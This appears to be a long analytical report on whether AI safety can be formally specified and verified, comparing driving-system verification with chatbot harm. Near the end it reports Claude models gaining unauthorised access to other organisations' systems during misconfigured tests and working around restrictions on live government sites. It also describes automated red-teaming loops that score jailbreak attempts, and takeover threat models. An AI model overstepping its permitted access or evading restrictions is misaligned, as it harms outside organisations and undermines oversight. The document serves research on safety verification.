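A developer who wanted a similar rule for a chatbot might start with a list of banned phrases. A program can easily check answers against the list, but this check misses harmful advice that is worded differently and blocks useful warnings. For example, the sentence "Bleach and ammonia together give off a toxic gas" warns readers of a danger, but it also tells them how to make the gas.

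The developer could define harm by its effects instead, and require for every answer that

P(harm | answer) − P(harm | no answer) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number that society chooses. Bengio's guardrail estimates a similar quantity. The trouble is that the effect depends on the reader. Two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol are an ordinary adult dose, but they are dangerous advice for someone who has already taken the day's maximum. If the inequality has to hold for every possible reader, hardly any answer will pass. If it only has to hold on average, an answer that seriously harms one reader in 10,000 passes with ε = 0.001, and a service that gives this answer to 10 million people harms 1,000 of them.

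The developer could avoid predicting effects by requiring that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful. Courts do something similar when they consider what a person knew. But nobody can reliably determine what a model believes from its billions of parameters, and asking the model only produces another output that needs checking. A model could also meet the requirement through ignorance. If it knows nothing about drug interactions, it can recommend a dangerous combination without believing the advice is harmful, and so still comply.

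The specification could rely on human judgement instead of the model's beliefs, and count an answer as harmful if most members of an expert panel say it is. This works for clear cases, but the panel will split over advice on how to take an illegal drug more safely, or on whether to fast for a week. People disagreed even about car trajectories, which are much simpler to compare. No panel can read millions of answers a day either, so the developer would have to train a classifier to imitate the panel and require every answer to score below a threshold.

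This last version is precise enough for a program to check, but it specifies a score instead of harm. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose the classifier misses one harmful answer in 1,000 and an attacker tries 10,000 of them. If the misses are independent, about ten will get through, and the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. Training can have the same effect without an attacker, because it favours whatever scores well, including answers the classifier misjudges.

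*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a specification problem in software that creates dangerous traffic for testing cars. Earlier generators typically minimised a weighted score and checked validity separately, so a scenario could score well and still fail the check. In some cases the score also rewarded the tested car for keeping its distance, and the optimiser achieved this by moving the attacking car away, which cancelled the attack. Zeng and colleagues derive both the optimisation target and the validity check from a single signal temporal logic specification, which also states which car each clause may move. This raised the rate of valid scenarios by 0.14 over a score tuned for each type of scenario. The method works because a dangerous cut-in can be written as a formula, which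 is not true of "harmful advice".

A chatbot that never answers would satisfy a specification that only prohibits harmful advice. The developer therefore also has to require helpfulness, which is at least as hard to define as harmful advice.

These attempts fail for different reasons, and it helps to distinguish how far a safety requirement can be written down at all:

- Safety is *formally specifiable* if people can state what it requires in a form that a computer can check.
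- It is *informally specifiable* if people can state it in mathematics or philosophy, but nobody can turn the statement into a workable computation.
- It is *non-specifiable* if nobody will ever manage to write it down.

Formal verification can only use formally specifiable requirements, such as keeping a safe following distance. The inequality about harm is, for now, informally specifiable, because its meaning is fairly clear but no program can compute the probabilities for real readers. Good advice on whether to leave a marriage may be non-specifiable. A general assistant handles requests of all three kinds, often in one conversation.

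The limits of what can be formally specified can change. Drivers once relied on their own judgement of "safe distance", but engineers made it formally specifiable by agreeing on a measurable substitute and accepting that it didn't match the original concept exactly. Hasuo compares such requirements to contracts between a technology and society. It is harder to say whether society can agree on a substitute for "harmful" that stays adequate when a system is optimised to satisfy it.

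### Specifying the whole system

A component that is hard to specify may not need its own specification. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Seshia and co-authors, proposes specifying the complete system instead, for example by requiring a car to keep a minimum distance from pedestrians.

Specifying the whole system works for driving because someone can measure afterwards how close the car came to a person. A chatbot's complete system includes its reader, and the harm may occur months after the conversation, with no sensor to record it. The approach suits some agents much better. If an agent manages a company's files, "every deleted file has a backup" is a requirement on the whole system, and ordinary software can check it regardless of the model's internal reasoning. That requirement would not cover a cruel email the same agent might write to an employee. The approach therefore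 helps where the harm is a state that someone can observe and describe.

### Cautious rules and learned rules

A rule can also be sufficient for safety without defining safe behaviour. A car that keeps the RSS distance avoids one kind of collision under the stated assumptions, even though the distance does not describe good driving and many drivers leave less space without crashing.

A medicines assistant could have a similar rule that it may only state doses from the official leaflet, which a program can check against a table. The rule prevents invented doses, but it doesn't protect a reader who has already taken the daily maximum. The developer could require the assistant to ask about earlier doses, then about other medicines, then about liver disease. Each added requirement removes a risk but turns away more people who need an answer, including doctors with a good reason to exceed the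 leaflet's dose. This trade can be acceptable for a single well-understood danger, but to prevent all harmful advice this way, the developer would first need a list of the dangers.

Learning the specification from examples avoids writing such a list. Censi and colleagues consider a car's minimum clearance from obstacles a good candidate for learning, since it varies with local driving culture. They keep hand-written safety rules at the top of the ranking so that even deliberately misleading data can't override them. Chang and colleagues adjusted the ranking separately for each traffic scenario and raised agreement with human preferences from 81% to almost 86%. But they fitted the rankings to those same preferences, so this gain does not predict performance in a new scenario.

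In Censi's design, learning fills in details beneath a top safety rule that somebody has already written. For harmful advice, that top rule is missing, and a learned version of it would be another score open to Goodhart's law.

### Letting AI draft and people audit

AI might write the specification, with people checking the result. Traffic law is a useful test because experts can say what the rules mean. A system called TR2MTL used GPT-4 to translate traffic rules into temporal logic with 72.91% accuracy, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

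In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to translate 20 rules about the solid white line from German court decisions into logic. GPT-4.1 was far from the strongest model by then. It translated 12 rules correctly when given the other 19 as examples, and 11 when the rules were in a simplified, more logical English. It translated 15 correctly when the prompt made it identify who does what, describe the traffic scene, and then write the logic. With 20 rules, each one is worth five percentage points, so the differences are uncertain.

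The errors are more informative than the scores. One translation turned a lane for going straight *or* turning left into a lane for doing both at once. Every method failed on the rule against starting to overtake when the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because the translation lost the link between the narrow lane and the ban. "Safe distance" became a formal term with no numerical value. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban, because the target language has no operators for time. STL would have avoided this error, but not the others.

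A restricted vocabulary prevents some mistakes. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate instructions to robots, such as visiting street 5 without ever entering parking lot 2, into temporal logic formulas. A small model only chooses among permitted answers to questions such as "which place must the robot avoid?", so the formula is always grammatical. It can still be wrong, for instance if the model swaps the two places. The vocabulary also has to cover everything the user might want, which is realistic for a robot with a map but much less realistic for an assistant that people can ask anything.

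Even stronger models have struggled to write software specifications. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which uses real programming tasks, an audit accepted only 31.0 to 49.2% of the specifications written by Claude Opus 4.8. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports that 8.6% of attempts by 25 open-weight models passed an automatic check with the best of four prompting methods. The other methods scored zero because of faults such as missing modules, so these results are weak evidence of whether the models understood the requirements.

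A specification can also pass every automatic check and still have a gap like the one in the file-compression requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in 1,403 C programs, 903 of which were wrong. They gave GPT-5.5 and two other models the requirement and the code, without saying whether the code was correct. A faithful specification should make verification fail on a wrong program. Some of the specifications were too weak to exclude the bug, and others described what the faulty code did instead of what it should have done. Better prompts did not fully prevent these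 errors. Such errors are a serious problem for a plan in which AI writes both the program and the specification, since a proof may succeed only because the two share a mistake.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that a vote among several models can pick the wrong answer, because different models tend to make the same translation errors. Amster and colleagues had more success with translating back, where one model explains the formal specification in plain English without seeing the original requirement, and another compares the explanation with the requirement. They scored each method by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of unfaithful ones it rejected. A single model that saw both the requirement and the specification scored between 80 and 84%, depending on the formal language. Translating back scored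 between 88 and 93%.

People still have to decide whether the English version is what they want, and they are poor at auditing formulas directly. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether STL rules would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. Their answers were right 45% of the time on average. They also tended to approve whatever they saw, which is dangerous in an auditor. Experts also make mistakes when writing specifications. A careful human review of the 300 reference specifications in *AuXSpec* (2026) found errors in 21, and an attempted proof exposed one more.

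Better presentation can greatly improve how accurately people audit formal rules. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested this on rules about who may use which files and services in a cloud system. When people reviewed changes to the rules, readable summaries that software had checked against the formal version raised their accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%. Human auditing is therefore more promising than the STL experiment suggests, at least where the rules concern something as definite as access to a file.

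Lahiri (2026) explains in *Intent Formalization* that better tools alone can't ensure a specification is correct, because "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". Someone who asks a program to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] may want [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], and only that person knows which. Expert reviewers rated one AI-written specification for finding the common elements of two lists as strong, even though returning an empty list always satisfied it. An automatic test caught the error by changing correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

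Lahiri's most practical suggestion is to ask the user about concrete cases. A tool called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The same method could be used to show people an AI's advice and a description of its reader, and ask them whether the advice is harmful.

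The person who wants duplicates removed can decide what that means, but nobody has the final say on what counts as harmful advice, because the reader, the reader's family, the developer and the public all have a stake and may disagree. Driving has legislatures, courts and standards bodies to settle such disputes, and an assistant's specification would need institutions that could do the same.

### An experiment that could decide it

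Most of these studies compare a translation with a reference answer, which open-ended tasks lack. A better test would start with one narrow subject, such as doses of non-prescription medicines. Two teams of pharmacists and engineers, both with AI assistance, would separately write formal specifications of acceptable advice and apply them to the same few thousand answers. How often their verdicts differed would measure how much of "harmful" they had left undefined, much as the competing counts of cut-ins do for driving.

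An optimiser would then search for answers that pass both specifications, and independent clinicians would judge the answers it found. If they found no harmful answers in a random sample of about 3,000 that passed, the teams could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 passing answers is harmful. The teams would also need to check whether the harmful share stays that low when the optimiser searches ten or a hundred times longer. If it rises, the specifications are proxies and Goodhart's law applies. The teams would also have to count the useful answers that their specifications block, because otherwise a specification that blocked every answer would score best.

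Success with doses would support the view that safe behaviour can be specified for bounded tasks, but would settle little about a general assistant. The experimenters would have to repeat the test with diet, then money, then family disputes. If agreement between the teams collapsed as the subjects widened, however much time and help they had, that would be strong evidence that safe behaviour cannot be specified for open-ended tasks. If the teams kept agreeing, and the optimiser still found nothing harmful, the sceptics would have to explain why.

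## Can the world a general AI acts in be modelled?

Even if pharmacists agreed on a formal definition of harmful advice about doses, a verifier would still need a world model to work out how a particular answer would affect the person reading it. Engineers have usable world models for driving, and how they got them shows what a general assistant would need.

### Why traffic is manageable

The driving models leave out most of the world. The operational design domain excludes the roads, weather and speeds that the makers haven't studied, and basic mechanics covers the motion of the cars. Other drivers are harder to model. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes only a limit, b_max, on how hard the car in front can brake, instead of predicting what its driver will do. The same limit applies whatever the driver's state or reason for braking.

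Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for people in general. They call it nondeterminism: the model gives a set of possible behaviours without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. A set of possible behaviours can stay readable because it doesn't predict which one will happen.

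The set of behaviours a model allows needs a boundary that someone can justify. For braking, tyre grip provides a measurable limit, since an ordinary car on a dry road starts to skid at a deceleration of around 10 m/s². If the model also allowed cars in the next lane to swerve across at any moment, no following distance would be safe, so there would be no safety guarantee to prove.

### Describing traffic in Scenic

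Worst-case limits don't show how often a situation arises. For that, engineers can write scenarios in a probabilistic programming language, in which some values are drawn at random, so each run gives a different result. Scenic is one such language for traffic and other physical scenes. The programmer places objects relative to one another and to a map, gives ranges for their positions and speeds, and adds conditions that every scene must meet. Objects can also have behaviours, such as following a lane until another car comes within 15 m and then braking. Scenic draws scenes at random, discards those that break the conditions, and passes the rest to a simulator.

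A program for the following-distance rule might put the front car 40 to 60 m ahead, travelling at 15 to 25 m/s and braking at 2 to 8 m/s². Another engineer can read this in a minute and question the upper limit of 8 m/s². Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write such programs for other domains, because models trained on human code tend to write code that humans can follow. They expect accuracy to be the main difficulty.

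For example, if the car-following program draws the braking rate evenly from its range, one encounter in 60 involves braking harder than 7.9 m/s². Real drivers may brake that hard far less often, and running the program would not reveal the error. An event such as a mattress falling off a lorry appears only if somebody wrote it into the program.

### A school bus in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped. This rule is about as clear as traffic rules get, and it would be a short formula in signal temporal logic.

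On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

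The rule was fine, and at first the car obeyed it. The failure was in judging whether the lights on the street counted as "active signals", which in this case depended on a person in another state. Anyone proving that the car obeys the rule would have had to assume that this person answers correctly. Restricting the car to its operational design domain would not have prevented the failure, because the car was supposed to work on a city street on a clear morning.

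Waymo's engineers already knew about the problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, had opened an investigation in October 2025 after its staff saw a media report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta. Topka, the director of its defects office, later wrote to Waymo about a letter listing 19 such incidents under Texas and Austin law. The defect, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), was that cars that had stopped for a bus would set off again while it was still signalling them to stop. Waymo said it had finished installing corrected software by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

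NHTSA is now examining whether the correction worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents came after the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. More people were watching for violations by then, so the new software may still have helped. But the incidents suggest that it is hard to make a rule work on real streets even when engineers know exactly where it fails.

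Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The filings came days after California barred the cars from its freeways (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Traffic cones and police hand signals change what the rules require without changing the map, so a model built on the map becomes temporarily out of date.

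### Bodies, minds and missing data

People are much harder to model than streets. Dickson argues that all the most serious AI threats involve human bodies or minds, and that nobody is close to modelling either precisely. Dickson says that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell, a stripped-down "minimal" cell of about 2 billion atoms chosen to keep the problem manageable. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one body for a year would take about 10^18 times as much computation, even if human cells were that simple and didn't affect one another.

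Text raises a different difficulty, because the developer can't tell in advance whose mind to model. Someone who gets a paragraph about vaccines from a chatbot may post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. Even a true sentence or a genuine photograph can mislead people when taken out of context.

Dickson adds that a simulation needs starting data, which may be harder to get than the model. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1,400 terabytes, and people had checked only hundreds of its roughly 57,000 cells for errors. At that rate, mapping the whole brain of just one of the chatbot's readers would take about 1.4 billion terabytes.

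Omohundro replied that physics already has a complete set of laws for everyday matter, and that engineers have reliable models built on them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how researchers might prove that a simpler model is a sound abstraction of these laws, with a specification that forbids the AI from creating conditions in which the laws might not hold. They accept that the computation would be immense, and suggest building the model from modules, in the way scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. This answers the objection that the laws are missing, but researchers can't work out the state of a particular person's liver from the laws alone.

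Dickson's standard of precision is too high in some cases, though. Proving that a following distance is safe doesn't require a map of the driver's brain, and Ammann's proposed test for viruses covers only whether a viral protein could let the virus into human cells. The objection is serious where no simple, cautious limit can replace the missing detail.

### What an uncertain model can guarantee

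The usual answer to complexity is to include the uncertainty in the model and let the verifier count it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a small example of how this would work. Suppose a verifier has proved that an agent stays safe for n steps according to the model, and suppose that at each step the model has a chance of at most ε (epsilon) of being wrong. The agent is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

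(1 − ε)^n.

The proof applies if the world follows the model at every step. If the world has followed the model so far, it does so at the next step with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these probabilities over n steps gives the bound.

| Chance of error per step (ε) | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 37% | practically 0% |
| 0.000001 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

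A model with a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives only 37% assurance over 10,000 steps. An agent that issues a command every three seconds takes that many steps in a little over eight hours. For 99% assurance over the same run, the model's error rate must be a hundred times lower. These percentages are minimums, since a wrong prediction often does no harm.

Approving the agent for shorter periods helps less than the table suggests. A single period of 100 steps has 99% assurance at ε = 0.0001, but assurance over a hundred such periods in a row is back down to 37%. The breaks between periods are useful only if someone uses them to check the model against what happened and correct it.

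The formula is easy, but finding ε is hard. One way is to compare the model's predictions with reality many times. As with failure-free miles, it takes about 3 million independent successes to show with 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million. A car that predicts its neighbours' positions ten times a second makes 3 million predictions in about 83 hours. Successive predictions are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer independent checks. But a fleet can keep collecting them, whereas no comparable system collects the outcomes of medical advice.

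Even a well-measured ε describes only past conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues say that developers should assume conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations.

The agent's own planning can also make ε misleading. Suppose the model is wrong about one plan in a million, and the agent searches a million plans for the one with the best predicted result. The model then has a 63% chance of being wrong about at least one of them. If the error makes a bad plan look excellent, the agent will pick it. A developer who measured ε on ordinary plans would therefore underestimate it for the plans that a strong optimiser chooses.

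### Error bounds for learned models

A machine would have to learn a model of its surroundings from data if they are too complicated to describe by hand. Many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. In principle, Bayesian inference solves this by keeping every theory that fits the data and weighting each by its probability. If theories with 95% of the weight imply that a compound is harmless and the rest imply that it is toxic, the verifier has to allow for a 5% chance that it is toxic.

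Nobody can do this calculation exactly for realistic problems, but Dalrymple and colleagues point to two ways to approximate it. The first is to train a neural network to produce theories in proportion to their probability, which it should do more accurately with more training. The second is sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a large collection of candidate theories and adjusts their weights as data arrive. These weights converge on the right ones as the number of samples grows.

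These results bound a different error from the one in the formula. If 1% of 10,000 independently drawn theories predict harm, the sampling error in that figure is only about 0.2 percentage points either way. But if none of the theories allows for liver disease, drawing more of them reduces the sampling error without correcting the omission. Convergence in the limit also doesn't give a value of ε after any particular amount of computation. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* cites methods that are closer to what the formula requires, because they measure the error an abstraction introduces. However, an estimate of that error based on an agent's experience mainly covers situations the agent has already met.

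ARIA's programme is trying to widen what such models can express. Ammann wants its modelling language to handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can responsibly assign a probability. According to the thesis, verifiers in climate science, epidemiology and economics may have to check that a model is consistent rather than correct. That is a sensible aim for science, but a safety guarantee most needs the model to be correct, and a consistent model can still describe the world wrongly.

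### Does a dangerous plan imply a predictable world?

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible, because many of the scenarios that worry people most depend on an AI having one. In these scenarios, an AI escapes human control by carrying out a complicated plan very reliably, which requires it to predict the world well.

This is a good argument against anyone who believes both that the world is hopelessly unpredictable and that an AI will outmanoeuvre everyone in it. But it doesn't prove that a verifier would have a usable model. The accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can audit, and it might not exist until the AI is already dangerous.

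An attacker can also succeed with a much worse model than a defender needs. Suppose one person in 10,000 falls for a certain fraudulent email. Someone who sends it to a million people can expect about 100 victims without being able to predict how any particular person will respond. To prove that the emails are harmless, a verifier would have to show that none of the recipients would fall for them. Plans can also succeed because the planner corrects them as things go wrong. And the argument doesn't cover accidental harm, which requires no predictive ability.

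### Assumptions of different sizes

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world. They conclude that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by any other means.

Medicine is a partial counterexample. Regulators approve drugs without a model of the human body because trials measure the outcome directly. Regulators must still assume that future patients will resemble the volunteers, but that is a much smaller assumption than a complete theory of how the drug acts.

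The reply is stronger for disasters that must not happen even once. Nobody can run trials of such disasters, so any assurance has to come from some account of how the world works.

### Limits on what readers do

A general assistant affects the world mostly through people who read its answers, so its world model needs a bound on how readers might react, similar to b_max. Without one, a proof has to cover every possible reaction, and hardly any answer will pass. If the developer excludes harmful reactions by assumption, the proof succeeds but is worthless, because it assumes what it was meant to show.

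Limits on what readers are *able* to do look the most promising. Suppose a company's payment system requires a second signature before an employee can send more than £1,000 a day, and 100 employees use an AI assistant. However persuasive the assistant is, each employee acting alone can send at most £1,000, so the company can lose at most £100,000 a day this way. Calculating this bound doesn't require predicting how employees respond to persuasion, but the bound fails if the payment system doesn't work or the assistant persuades two employees to sign for each other. It also covers only money sent through that system, and an employee could still be bullied, misinformed or talked into resigning.

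A developer could instead assume a limit on what readers are *likely* to do, for example that at most 2% of them follow a certain kind of bad advice. Experiments could test such a figure. But while improving a car's software doesn't change how well its tyres can grip, a more persuasive model could raise the 2% to 10%. The limit would then depend on the system it was supposed to help verify, and someone would have to measure it again for each new model.

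A worst-case proof about an assistant is possible only in a fairly narrow set of cases, where permissions, money or equipment restrict what a reader can do. If the harm is a false belief or a bad decision about the reader's own life, no obvious limit is both true and tight enough to be useful.

### Digital surroundings and the open web

The prospects for modelling are much better when an agent works entirely inside a computer. The rules of chess fit on a page and describe the game exactly, so ε is zero for the game itself, however many moves it lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues use chess to argue that a world model can be far simpler than a skilled player's strategy, and therefore easier to verify. They also point to planning programs that search an exact model for a plan that reaches a goal and meets a safety requirement, so the plan is correct as soon as the program finds it.

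Plenty of useful work takes place in environments that can be modelled. An agent that reorganises files on an isolated machine acts on a system whose code is fully available. In one of the GS AI examples, an AI allocates computing power among a data centre's customers, and the model covers the separation between customers, the available resources and the secured hardware.

The model is no longer exact once the agent connects to systems whose code the verifier doesn't have. A commenter on Dickson's article asks how to prove that a program never sends a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. A specification could forbid the program to contact anything, but the program would then be of little use. If it may contact other systems, verification requires knowing how all of them behave, including the faults their makers haven't found.

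An assumption of isolation can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected. A proof that assumed isolation and concluded that the agent could harm nobody outside the simulation would have been valid, but it would not have protected those organisations.

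The formula (1 − ε)^n fits this kind of error badly if ε is read as a small, independent risk at each step. One wrong setting made the model of the surroundings wrong from start to finish in more than one run. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner. Finding out how often the assumption had failed also took a lot of work. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that mattered, then widened the search to about 481 million and found no other case as serious.

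Models have also acted on websites that everyone knew were real. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took actions it should not have taken on live sites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in some cases worked around restrictions. The company found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the security incidents. They are hard to capture in a world model because a website is only partly a digital object. Its pages follow exact rules, but submitting a form may create work for officials who take the contents seriously. A copy of the site's code would not predict what those officials do next.

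Engineers can at least verify isolation, because the software and settings that keep a machine off the internet are a bounded target. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut live web access from its internal evaluations. Car makers face a similar choice with an operational design domain, since keeping the system inside the surroundings they have modelled is easier than modelling everything outside. The restriction limits an agent more than a car, because booking, buying, filing and corresponding all require live web access.

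## What searching for failures can show

A proof needs a world model that a verifier can analyze, and such models are hard to build. Hasuo says that building a model of a machine takes months, and that Simulink, a common tool for the job, suits numerical simulation better than logical verification. Falsification, the search for a single run in which the system breaks its specification, needs only a working simulator, but it doesn't produce a proof.

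### How falsification works

Suppose a car must keep the RSS distance from the car in front for 20 seconds. In signal temporal logic (STL), the requirement is

G_[0,20] (gap ≥ d)

where d is the required distance. The simulator plays out one scenario and records the gap and the speeds. A monitoring program then computes the robustness value r, a number saying by how much the run satisfies the requirement (positive) or violates it (negative). Here it is the smallest margin during the run:

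r = the minimum of gap(t) − d(t) over 0 ≤ t ≤ 20

An optimiser uses r to decide which scenario to try next, and the loop repeats until r falls below zero. An invented search might go like this:

| Run | Front car starts braking after | Braking rate | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 s | 3 m/s² | 5 m |
| 2 | 6 s | 5 m/s² | 0.8 m |
| 3 | 4 s | 5 m/s² | −0.3 m |

Harder braking shrank the margin, so the optimiser kept that change and tried an earlier start. In the third run, the cars did not collide, but the gap was 30 cm shorter than the rule allows. This single counterexample is enough to show that the system does not meet its specification in this simulator.

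The search depends on a graded score. If the monitor reported only "pass" or "fail", the first two runs would get the same result, and nothing would steer the optimiser towards the harder braking.

STL also has rules for scoring longer requirements. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, "at some moment" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts' values. The last rule can mislead a search when the parts have different units. Suppose a car must keep its speed below 120 km/h and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute (rpm). With 5 km/h and 300 rpm to spare, the combined value is 5. Bringing the engine closer to its limit doesn't change that value until fewer than 5 rpm remain, so the optimiser gets almost no guidance about the engine.

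Some requirements have no natural margin. In one of Hasuo's examples, a car in first gear above 3,500 rpm must shift into second gear within one second. A car can't be nearly in second gear, so the score gives less information about near misses.

### Failures that random tests miss

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) described it as still unclear whether logic-guided falsification would work on AI controllers, which are statistical and hard to interpret. The annual ARCH-COMP competition has since provided some evidence. Each tool gets ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

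In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) compare the 2025 results with those of their own tool, LLM-Falsifier, which uses a language model as the optimiser. Four of the requirements apply to learned controllers, three to a neural network that levitates a magnet and one to a network that runs a steam condenser. The table gives the number of successful attempts and, in brackets, the average number of simulations per successful attempt.

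| Requirement | FReaK (best competition tool) | Random sampling | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, NN | 10 of 10 (2.0) | 10 of 10 (38.6) | 1 of 10 (97.0) |
| Magnet, NNβ | 10 of 10 (30.9) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Magnet, NNx | 10 of 10 (192.3) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
| Steam condenser | 10 of 10 (45.1) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

FReaK fits a simplified model to the simulations it has already run, then uses that model to pick the next input. It found a violation of every requirement in every attempt. On NNβ, random sampling found no failure in 15,000 simulations, while FReaK needed about 31 on average to find one.

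LLM-Falsifier had a smaller budget of 100 simulations per attempt, but it had the advantage of a prompt that names the signals, such as "throttle" and "brake". One requirement limits a simulated car's speed to 120 during its first 20 seconds. Full throttle with no braking breaks this limit by about 0.2, and LLM-Falsifier found a counterexample in its first simulation every time. Random sampling found none in 15,000 simulations, because it picks seven throttle settings and three brake settings at random, and the combination rarely makes the car go fast enough. Across all 21 requirements, LLM-Falsifier came first or tied for first on 14.

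It also failed completely on four, including NNβ and the steam condenser. An engineer who had only this tool would have seen no failure in 1,000 simulations of a controller with a known fault. A search that finds no failure therefore doesn't prove by itself that there is no fault, because the search may be bad at finding it.

Search is also the main way to test driving planners, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) compared three search methods on Apollo, an open-source driving system, with 40 iterations each. Random search brought the car no closer than 8.92 m to an obstacle, an existing guided tool brought it within 3.57 m, and the paper's new method produced two collisions. In one of them, Apollo planned a path across a solid double yellow line and hit a traffic cone. Forty iterations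 are too few to rank the methods reliably, but the planning fault is a useful finding regardless of how the search found it.

A search can also produce useless failures, for example by having another car ram the tested one. Testers of driving systems therefore separate avoidable collisions, which engineers need to fix, from unavoidable ones. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) used language models to write dangerous scenarios for the driving simulator CARLA. With CARLA's built-in driver, it labelled 39.8% of the collisions it found as avoidable, compared with 30.9% for the better of two earlier tools. In an exploratory test with a learned controller, the figure was 84.1%. These percentages are not crash rates for ordinary traffic, because the software chose the scenarios to cause crashes.

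### The same loop with text

Automated red-teaming applies this loop to a language model. One model, the attacker, writes a prompt. The target answers, and a third model, the judge, scores the answer. If the prompt asks for something forbidden, a refusal might score 1 out of 10, a vague answer 4, and complete instructions 9. The attacker receives the score and writes another prompt, much as the optimiser tried harder braking.

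Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that are likely as well as possible. Engineers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, where a simulator can always cause a crash by adding enough bad luck. The method assigns a probability to each disturbance and searches for the failing sequence with the highest product

P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ).

If one failure needs three independent disturbances with a 10% chance each, its probability is 0.001. A failure that needs a single disturbance with a 1% chance is ten times as likely, so the search ranks it first. This ranking transfers well to text because a language model already assigns a probability to every possible next word. The search can then favour ordinary sentences that produce a harmful answer over gibberish that no user would type. However, a sentence's probability under the model may differ from how often real users write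 it.

Automated auditing agents vary whole situations. A developer gives the agent an instruction such as "find out whether this model will deceive its employer". The agent invents a company, plays the user, fakes the results of any software the target model tries to use, and changes the story depending on what the target does. A judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic released an open-source tool of this kind, Petri, in 2025.

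All these methods search a much larger space than testing in a driving simulator does. The speed-limit problem has ten adjustable numbers, and a small change in throttle usually changes the speed only slightly. A 200-word message from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10^940 possible versions, and changing one word can turn a refusal into an answer. Testing small changes is therefore less informative, which is one reason to use a language model as the attacker. It can generate a message based on a new idea instead of slightly altering the last one.

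### What replaces the robustness value

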